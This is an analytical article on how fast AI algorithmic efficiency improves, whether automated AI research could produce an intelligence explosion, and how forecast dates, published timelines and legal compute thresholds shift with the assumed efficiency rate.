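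In the example from Gundlach and colleagues, growing compute raised the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM by 63% a year without any new method. If a measured gain of 3 times a year included that 63%, new methods contributed only 1.84 times a year, and r falls from 0.96 to 0.53. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) also suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r and raise the efficiency rate needed for acceleration from 3.2 to 10 times a year, even if experiments were no limit.

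An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues describes an extreme version of this limit. Capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as

C = min(A, T) × T.

With T at 100 and A at 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 increases capability to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until compute grows too, so even a huge further advance by automated researchers would not help on existing chips.

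They also offer the reply that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. On that view, the historical pattern reflects what researchers were looking for. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that improve models of the current size.

Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them already. He also points out that some ideas are only worth trying on large models. For example, training a model to reason would probably have been wasted effort with GPT-2 but became very valuable at the scale of GPT-4. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many changes that look good in small models and fail in large ones. But Ho doesn't rule out that automated researchers much better than people would find such methods.

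His own higher estimate of the efficiency rate makes acceleration more likely, but the role of training scale makes it less likely, and overall he now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before examining the evidence. He puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. Davidson, after considering limits on experiment compute, put the chance of nearly the same event at 10 to 40%.

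The limit on training scale may not apply to gains from better data, because a company can improve its training text or practice tasks without enlarging its models. Ho raises the possibility that better reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, could drive an explosion. He adds that data improvements might also depend on scale.

However, data also has limits. Forethought notes that developers have improved data mostly by collecting the best of what people already know, either by filtering text or by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI systems surpass the experts, that source runs out, and the systems would have to construct better examples themselves, partly by thinking for longer, which uses scarce compute. If better data accounts for much of the measured rate of efficiency gains, forecasts that extrapolate that rate past human level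 are too optimistic.

Even if AI systems match human researchers on familiar methods, they might fall behind on the ones they have just invented. Current models need many examples to learn anything well. They know the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but a method that an AI system invented last week would have none of these.

Forethought concludes that both problems would slow progress without preventing acceleration. If each step takes less time than the last, that remains true when every step takes 50% longer, provided the percentage stays constant. If good examples become harder to construct at each level of ability, the percentage grows and could cancel the acceleration. But data in many areas has already been approaching the level of the best experts, and if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

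### Dividing work among many researchers

Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team, whereas adding a second identical factory doubles the output of goods. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models of AI have left out this constraint on research.

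The exponent λ in Jones's law allows for some duplicated work. But with any positive λ, adding enough researchers can speed up progress without limit. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test changes in sequence.

He therefore adds a quantity called parallelization technology, which covers the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and combining research. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. Useful research input is then the smaller of two amounts: the research input available, and the amount that the current parallelization technology can put to use. Progress takes one of three courses after automation:

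1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the standard result holds.
2. If it improves more slowly than that but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates less sharply.
3. If it only keeps up with the growing difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

Suppose r is 2 and λ is 1, so research needs 1.41 times as much useful input after each doubling of efficiency to keep the same growth rate. If useful input also doubles each time, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If parallelization technology lets useful input rise only 1.6-fold, each doubling takes 0.88 times as long as the last, and if useful input rises 1.41-fold, the doubling time stays constant. Historical data can't distinguish these cases, because research teams were never large enough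 for the limit on parallelization to matter much. With this limit, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out.

Trammell distinguishes two obstacles. The first is that experiments take time, because many of their calculations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The second is that researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. This should be easier for AI systems than for people, since they can share code and records without years of education. He expects a large but one-time gain from this when AI takes over the research.

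*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of feedback in AI research, concludes that AI capability can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI took at least a month to produce, progress could still be faster than exponential, but capability would remain finite at every date.

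Some advantages of automated research don't depend on the number of researchers. AI systems could develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and they presumably won't leave to start competing companies. They might eventually think in more varied ways than human teams, although copies of one model currently share the same biases. Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, and his argument is mainly about when that will happen.

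He does not estimate how fast parallelization technology improves. To get an estimate, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The point at which extra agents stop helping would measure the limit of parallelization.

### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All these limits are tightest when the stock of chips is fixed. Over several years, better AI could help engineers design chips, and its revenue could pay for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes the others more productive. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

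Cunningham and colleagues restate the formal condition for accelerating growth. A square table, or matrix, lists for each pair of inputs the percentage by which a 1% increase in one speeds up the accumulation of the other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

Two feedback loops can accelerate growth together even if neither can alone. Suppose 1% better algorithms speed up work on algorithms by 0.7% and work on chips by 0.4%, while 1% better chips speed up work on chips by 0.7% and work on algorithms by 0.4%. Either sector alone has a feedback strength of 0.7, so its growth slows down. But if both improve by 1%, work in both speeds up by 1.1%. The combined strength, given by the eigenvalue, is 1.1, so growth accelerates.

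Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. That date depends on the calibration trends, which are as uncertain here as elsewhere. Trammell's objection also applies to any such model that lets research effort grow without accounting for how much of it is useful at once.

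They also find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation of tasks advances fast enough. A formula from Tadepalli shows why the speed of automation matters. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks and people do the rest. Even with unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is human labour and σ, here below 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 4 times human labour when AI does half the tasks, 100 times when it does 90%, and 10,000 times when it does 99%. Automating the last few tasks therefore raises the ceiling far more than automating the first half.

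### Whether the feedback sustains itself yet

To test the current situation roughly, Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop into three links. Efficiency raises AI capability, capability raises research effort, and research effort raises efficiency. They express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, and multiply the three. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff and chips don't grow.

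They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which each log point of efficiency adds about 6.5 points. The product then exceeds 1 if each point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The actual effect seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the fourfold estimate is too high. It also covers only labour. With a weight of 0.33 on labour, four times as much labour raises total research effort only 1.58-fold, or about 3% a point.

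This conclusion depends less on the disputed efficiency rate than it first appears to. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But at 6.5 index points for each log point, that gain alone would add 15 points a year, which would account for the whole rise in the index since April 2024 and leave nothing for the growth in training compute. If compute also grew fivefold a year, the slope would have to be about 3.8 to fit the index, which would put the threshold back above the estimate, at 12%.

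The 9% is easier to challenge because it is an average over all 16 points, and the effect has probably grown as models improved. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, each of those added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon become self-sustaining.

An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI research improves only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, but the total can't fall by more than half however efficient that part becomes. Or AI might improve quickly at tasks that a program can check, such as optimising code, and much more slowly at other work. Efficiency on benchmarks would then improve faster without a matching change in the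 economy.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calibration as very loose and as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Developers' evidence from 2026

AI systems now do much more of the work at the companies that develop them. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures measure activity, and more code isn't necessarily better code. OpenAI's figure is also a measure of research input. If that input is growing so much faster but efficiency isn't growing faster too, r is lower than the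 older data suggest.

Epoch AI tried to account for the difficulty of the work by examining contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It found that contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. This fourfold increase comes from one software project, and AI probably helps more with software than with choosing and interpreting experiments.

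There is also some evidence on research judgement from Anthropic, which compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In other tests, developers report that models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging.

Estimates of the overall productivity gain come mostly from asking people. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Such answers can be badly wrong. A 2025 experiment with experienced programmers found that AI made them slower.

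Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Labour productivity could still have risen fourfold, because that would raise research effort only 1.58-fold if compute has two thirds of the weight. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would raise the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 9-fold. Outsiders could easily miss a change of that size, because the widest published intervals for the yearly gain include both figures.

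## How the date of crossing a threshold depends on the rate

Forecasters can work out how far a forecast date moves when the efficiency rate changes, even before researchers agree on the rate. The date can move by a decade or not at all, depending on where the threshold comes from and whether compute growth slows.

### The crossing time

Suppose a capability requires D orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training runs use. Let c be the yearly growth of physical compute and a the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude. The two add on a logarithmic scale, so developers cover c + a orders of magnitude each year and reach the threshold after

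T = D / (c + a) years.

If compute grows fivefold a year, c is log₁₀ 5, or 0.70. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a is log₁₀ 3, or 0.48. Together they add 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million, takes 6/1.18, or 5.1 years, to close. The table gives the crossing time in years for the same gap at other rates.

| Efficiency rate (times a year) | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute grows 1.5 times a year | Compute stays constant |
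|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 6.7 | 16 | 31 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody has shown that any particular capability is six orders of magnitude away. But the two growth rates for compute are realistic. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the past trend at 4.6 times a year. In its middle scenario, compute grows about 1.6 times a year after 2030, because shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year while the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.3 times a year.

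The effect of a small change in the efficiency rate is the derivative of T with respect to a:

dT/da = −D / (c + a)² = −T / (c + a).

The rate of efficiency gains affects the crossing date most when the gap to the threshold is large and total growth is slow. Raising that rate from 3x to about 3.8x a year brings the crossing forward by 0.4 years if compute grows 5x a year, but by 1.2 years if compute grows 1.5x a year.

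The formula also makes the uncertainty in the crossing time lopsided. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI was that efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year, with an interval of 2 to 50. If compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the best guess gives a crossing time of 3.5 years, the low end 6.0 and the high end 2.5. If compute grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, the crossing times are 5.1, 12.6 and 3.2 years. Overestimating the efficiency rate therefore causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same factor. A forecaster who uses only a middle value for the rate will get an earlier date than the average over all the plausible rates.

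Uncertainty about the threshold can matter as much as uncertainty about the rate. Each extra order of magnitude in the gap adds 1/(c + a) years, which is 0.85 years at growth rates of 5 and 3. If the gap is two orders of magnitude larger or smaller, the date moves 1.7 years later or earlier, about as much as it moves when the efficiency rate changes from 3 to 10.

Compute growth may also slow partway through. Suppose compute grows 5 times a year for three years and 1.5 times a year after that. At an efficiency rate of 10, developers cover 5.1 of the six orders of magnitude before the slowdown and reach the threshold after 3.8 years. At a rate of 3, they cover only 3.5 before the slowdown and need 6.8 years, and at 1.57 they need almost 12. The efficiency rate determines how far developers get while compute is still growing fast, so an error in it shifts the date more than it would without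 the slowdown.

### Thresholds inferred from past progress

The table applies when the forecaster knows the gap independently of the efficiency rate, for instance from an estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Many forecasters instead extend a trend in capability. They measure how quickly capability has risen, decide how much further it has to rise, and convert that increase into effective compute. The efficiency rate then enters the calculation twice and cancels out.

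Suppose capability rose by h units a year in the past and has H units left to go. Effective compute grew by c + a orders of magnitude a year over the same period, so each order added h/(c + a) units. The remaining gap is

D = H × (c + a) / h,

and dividing by c + a to get the crossing time leaves T = H/h. A higher efficiency rate means that effective compute grows faster. It also means that past progress took more effective compute than the forecaster had thought, so the threshold must be further away. The two effects offset each other exactly.

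The same offset appears in a model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They use METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or grew by 1.19 log points a year. In their model,

growth of the time horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimated γ at 0.454 from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 gives effective compute growth of about 2.6 log points a year. After subtracting the growth of physical compute, they get 1.27 log points for efficiency, or about 3.5 times a year. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37 times a year.

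If the true γ is 0.35, the same data imply an efficiency rate of 7.7 instead of 3.5. But a horizon 100 times as long then requires 5.7 orders of magnitude more effective compute instead of 4.4. Developers would reach it after 3.9 years in either case, because the horizon takes that long to grow 100-fold on its past trend.

The split between compute and efficiency starts to matter when one of them changes pace. If their future growth rates are c′ and a′, the crossing time becomes

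T = (H/h) × (c + a) / (c′ + a′).

The next table applies this to a capability that would be reached in five years on the past trend, in which compute grew by a factor of 5 a year. In the third column, compute growth slows to a factor of 1.5 a year. In the last column, efficiency grows twice as fast in orders of magnitude, which means its yearly growth factor is squared, for example from 3 to 9.

| Past efficiency rate (times a year) | Inferred gap (orders of magnitude) | Years if compute slows | Years if efficiency growth doubles |
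|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 4.5 | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 60 | 12.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 |

A higher efficiency rate makes the forecast less sensitive to a compute slowdown, because compute then accounts for less of past progress. It also increases the effect of a speed-up in AI research. But the crossing time after a slowdown still ranges from 6 to 12 years, compared with 3 to 16 years when the gap was fixed in advance.

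Forecasters lose this protection if they update the rate in only one part of the calculation. Suppose someone infers a gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude using a rate of 3, then reads that the rate is really 10 and changes only the projection. The date moves from 5 years away to 3.5, although the capability trend has not changed. Using a rate of 10 throughout would have increased the gap to 8.5 orders of magnitude and left the date unchanged.

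### When efficiency gains depend on compute

So far we have assumed that efficiency keeps growing at its old rate after growth in compute slows, which may be too optimistic. In retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, 88% of the logarithm of the total efficiency gain came from changes whose advantage depends on the size of the training run. They conclude that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

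A slowdown in compute growth delays the date more if efficiency gains depend on compute. If efficiency grew threefold a year (0.48 orders of magnitude) while compute grew fivefold (0.70 orders), and 88% of the efficiency growth depended on compute, then growing compute contributed 0.42 orders a year to efficiency and the passage of time contributed 0.06. When compute growth slows to 1.5 times a year (0.18 orders), it is a quarter of its earlier rate in orders of magnitude, and the part of efficiency growth that depends on it also falls to a quarter, from 0.42 to 0.11. Total growth is then 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.06, or about 0.34 orders a year (0.339 before rounding), and a gap of six orders takes 17.7 years to close. If the efficiency gains came with time alone, it would take 9.2 years.

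In this example, the measured efficiency rate itself falls from 3 to about 1.5 times a year. But before the slowdown, both assumptions give the same crossing time of 5.1 years, so a record of steady growth can't show which is right. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, giving the years needed to cross six orders of magnitude after compute growth has slowed to 1.5 times a year.

| Past efficiency rate (times a year) | No gains depend on compute | 88% depend on compute | All depend on compute |
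|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| 60 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 9.6 |

At a past rate of 10, the crossing time shifts by more than six years if the gains depend on compute rather than time. Lowering the rate from 10 to 3 shifts it by about four years, assuming all gains come with time. For a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow, finding out what drives efficiency is therefore at least as useful as measuring the rate more precisely.

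The 88% figure probably overstates how much would be lost, because it includes the jump in efficiency when the Transformer first appeared as well as the growth of its advantage afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. At the 2023 scale, the combined gain from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing was about 1,300-fold. On these numbers, the initial jump accounted for roughly 53% of the logarithm of the total gain, and growing compute for only about 35%. If inventions that large kept arriving at the same average pace regardless of compute, only the 35% would slow, and the crossing would take about 11 years.

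But new inventions may also arrive more slowly when compute is scarce, because researchers need it for experiments. The model of Whitfill and colleagues takes this to the limit. It uses Jones's law of research with compute for experiments as the only input, so the growth of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth of compute. They also assume that companies keep dividing their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions. If compute growth halves, efficiency growth halves too, and so does the growth of the time horizon:

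future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

This corresponds to the last column of the table. The formula doesn't include the efficiency rate, so a forecaster who accepts the model can ignore the dispute over the rate's value, even during a slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, in which growth stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown moves the projected arrival of systems that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At a success rate of 80%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers make more of the progress toward them after the slowdown begins.

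Their evidence for the model is suggestive. A single slope relating the horizon to compute explained 91% of the variation within the two model families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. But the relation seemed to level off for the largest models, and allowing for that increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Including human researchers as a second input made little difference, since halving compute growth then lowered horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

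The model also assumes that more labour of any kind adds nothing, so AI systems doing the research cannot speed it up. It relies on the time horizon having grown at a constant rate, although Epoch AI found that growth sped up in October 2024. The dates of 2029 and 2033 may therefore both be too late. The delay between them is more informative, but it holds only if efficiency follows compute. Epoch AI reported recent gains in capability without much growth in training compute, which gives some reason to doubt that it does.

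### Legal thresholds in physical compute

Laws that single out the most powerful models use thresholds in physical compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York took this definition from California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In both states, the heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

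As efficiency rises, models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by *a* orders of magnitude a year, it falls tenfold in 1/*a* years. A capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ after 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or after one year if it improves tenfold each year. The same fall takes about five years at 1.57 times a year and seven months at 60 times a year. This calculation does not depend on the growth of physical compute. At annual improvements of 3 to 10 times, a developer training a model at the lower European threshold could, in about one to two years, match a model that only just qualifies under New York's law today.

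The right rate here is the one for catch-up progress. At MIRI's median of 16 times a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ten months. Some of that speed comes from distillation. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's law also covered models distilled from frontier models. The amended law's definition doesn't mention distillation, so it seems to count only a small model's own compute, even if the model was trained on a frontier model's outputs.

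Strong scale dependence would help regulators, because a training run just under a fixed compute threshold can't grow without crossing it and so gains nothing from methods that improve only as compute grows. If 88% of a threefold yearly gain depended on growing compute, the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall only 1.14-fold a year, and a tenfold fall would take about 17 years. But the records of catch-up progress contradict such strong dependence, since the savings they show don't require ever larger runs.

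Models below a fixed compute threshold can become much more capable and still fall further behind the leaders. Suppose the largest run today is exactly at the threshold, and each year compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. After five years, the best model just below the threshold has 243 times the effective compute of today's largest run, but is about three years behind the leaders. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, that model has 100,000 times the effective compute and is about two years behind. The threshold therefore fails quickly if the danger depends on what a model can do, but remains useful for longer if the danger depends on the model being ahead of everyone else's defences.

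The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require more legislation. California's Department of Technology will review the law's definitions every year from 2027, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *California SB 53*. In New York, the office in charge will publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend changes. A yearly review can keep up with efficiency gains of 2 or 3 times a year, but at 10 times a year, a threshold that was right at one review is ten times too high by the next.

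### How many models will cross the line

Efficiency matters much less for the number of models above a legal threshold. Epoch AI forecast this number in May 2025 in three steps:

1. Project the compute of the largest training run each year from investment in chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run.
2. Spread the other models below that maximum according to the distribution since 2010, adjusted for how many developers are expected near the top.
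3. Draw as many models from the distribution as developers are likely to release, and count those above the threshold.

The forecast covers "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations or users, and it counts several versions from one original training run as a single model. It includes three scenarios for the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest chip cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | First model above 10²⁸ FLOP |
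|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 2029 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 2028 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 2027 |

The first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Within five years of that date, dozens or hundreds of models would exceed this threshold. Raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would give regulators only about one more year before the count starts to climb, and the median scenario still has more than 100 models above it by 2030.

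These steps don't use an efficiency rate. Two runs of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP both count, even if one produces a far better model. Epoch AI left algorithmic progress out because there is little evidence about how it affects investment, and it could either raise or lower it. Better methods make the next model more valuable, which could attract more money. But if capabilities level off at some amount of effective compute, better methods would bring models to that point sooner, and investment might decline earlier.

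Leaving efficiency out makes the count more reliable than most forecasts discussed here. When Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its method on past data, forecasts two years ahead missed the yearly number of new models by 5 on average across the four highest thresholds, and forecasts five years ahead missed by 8.5. But the count does not indicate what the models will be able to do. In the median scenario, 235 models exceed the threshold by 2030, whether efficiency grows twofold or tenfold a year.

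Efficiency gains do cause a problem when outsiders have to identify models over the compute threshold without figures from developers. To find models that might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched for any that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have used that much. This search becomes less reliable as methods improve, because later models need less compute to reach the same score. If efficiency triples each year, a model released three years later can match the score with 1/27 of the compute. If it improves tenfold each year, the model needs only 1/1,000. Without disclosure from developers, regulators would need to know the efficiency rate to tell which models the law covers.

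## What published forecasts assumed and how their dates move

Many AI forecasts build on *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone would train transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, a lower rate than nearly every estimate published since. Later forecasters raised the rate, and some now start from trends in what AI systems can do.

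### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra set her threshold by taking a weighted average of several guesses at the training compute required. Most were based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and one on all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. The resulting threshold was about twelve orders of magnitude above the roughly 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and her median date was in the early 2050s.

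Her main source for the efficiency rate was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also knew that commercial programs for a type of optimisation problem had halved their running time every 13 months for 21 years, and that a 2013 survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, at 1.3 times a year, which is equivalent to a halving time of 2.6 years. Her reasons were that researchers can't work directly on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet, as they can on a narrow test with a clear score, and that such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

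Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on the efficiency part of her model than on any other, and that many readers would want to change it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that her efficiency assumption was the main reason her date was about twenty years too late. He compares her assumptions with later figures from Epoch AI, which put efficiency growth at 3-fold a year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. Efficiency accounts for about three quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale.

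Alexander doesn't give a date for a forecast in which only the efficiency rate changes, but a rough recalculation is possible. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2053 takes average growth of 0.36 orders a year. An efficiency rate of 1.3 supplies 0.11 of that, which leaves 0.25 for physical compute. Keeping the 0.25 and changing only the efficiency rate gives these dates:

| Efficiency rate (times a year) | Basis | Date |
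|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Cotra's assumption | 2053 |
| 1.7 | Hernandez and Brown, without her adjustment | 2045 |
| 3 | Epoch AI's figure | 2037 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess for all stages of training | 2030 |

The dates are approximate because the calculation treats her weighted average as a single threshold and spreads compute growth evenly over the period. They support Alexander's claim that changing one parameter could move the forecast by more than a decade. About half of the shift from 2053 to 2037 comes from her assuming slower progress than her source found, and the other half comes from the source itself.

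Alexander argues that the source's figure is low because matching AlexNet was an easy task, so researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while harder tasks left more room for progress. That may be right, but it doesn't establish that 3 times a year is the correct replacement. The usual figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models, which had a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. In the same calculation, 1.8 gives a date of 2044 and 6.3 gives 2031.

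A forecast with a single fixed rate leaves out that uncertainty. Two years after Cotra's report came out, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that she should have used probability distributions for efficiency and hardware prices. He also correctly guessed that efficiency would rise faster than she expected. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast today.

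Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* deals with the same two problems more openly. It uses a distribution for the rate in computer vision, then multiplies the rate by a second uncertain number for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative AI might be. That second number is a judgement from an internal poll, but users can see it and change it.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040. Alexander calls her original date twenty years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts, since the true date is still unknown.

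### Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept a compute threshold but dropped the fixed efficiency rate. He simulated how research spending improves both software and hardware. In his simulation, AI systems add to research input as they become able to do more of the research, so efficiency grows faster even before AI can do everything. According to Alexander, this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With Davidson's preferred settings, the model gives 2040.

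In this kind of model, the efficiency rate is a result of two other numbers, the growth of research input and the returns to research, r. Davidson's original settings had research input growing by about 18% a year and an r of 1.25. Together they give an efficiency rate of 1.18 to the power 1.25, or about 1.2 times a year. A forecaster who wants to raise that to 3 can do so in two ways:

- Keep r at 1.25 and let research input grow 2.4-fold a year.
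- Keep input growth at 18% and raise r to 6.6.

Both settings match the measured rate, so measuring it more precisely can't help a forecaster choose between them. But they imply very different rates of acceleration. If AI did all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and nothing else limited progress, each doubling of efficiency would take 0.87 times as long as the last with an r of 1.25, and 0.56 times as long with an r of 6.6.

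John Crox chose the first when he updated Davidson's model in 2025. He also lowered the threshold, from 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and worked out from Davidson's assumptions how much more effective compute would be needed to do all of them. He ran the two changes separately and together:

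| Version of the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and efficiency | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate of 2030 relies on both Epoch AI's growth figures and the lower threshold. Alexander attributes the date to Epoch AI's numbers and takes it as support for his argument about efficiency, but the growth figures alone bring the date forward by about five years, and the threshold alone by eight. The growth figures also combine efficiency with physical compute. Crox puts the original growth of effective compute at 2.5-fold a year and the updated growth at about 12-fold, and physical compute accounts for nearly half of that increase. The efficiency rate therefore explains perhaps two or three of the roughly eleven years between the first and last rows.

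The forecast depends most on the 2.5% threshold, which is also its least certain number. Crox admits that the figure is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1 to 10% reasonable. The distance from that threshold to full automation is Davidson's estimate, based partly on how animal behaviour changes with brain size.

Epoch AI's GATE, a 2025 model of AI and the economy, follows the same approach, with a threshold based on the brain, as in Cotra's model. It divides research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. Efficiency improves at a rate that depends on researchers, AI systems and compute for experiments. GATE predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2034 at its median settings, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

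A crude calculation shows roughly how far the GATE date could move. Suppose a fixed threshold is nine years away when compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold a year. Raising efficiency growth to tenfold a year would bring the date forward to 2031, and lowering it to 1.57-fold would push it back to 2037. GATE itself did not produce these dates, and feedback from AI research would probably shift them. A user of GATE would again have to decide whether a higher rate came from more research or from better returns on it.

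### Task length and a slowdown in compute

Whitfill and colleagues set their threshold by capability rather than compute, using tasks that take people a month. They expect AI to complete such tasks half the time by 2033 if OpenAI's compute grows as the company projects, or by 2029 if the past trend continues. Neither date depends on their efficiency rate of 3.5 times a year.

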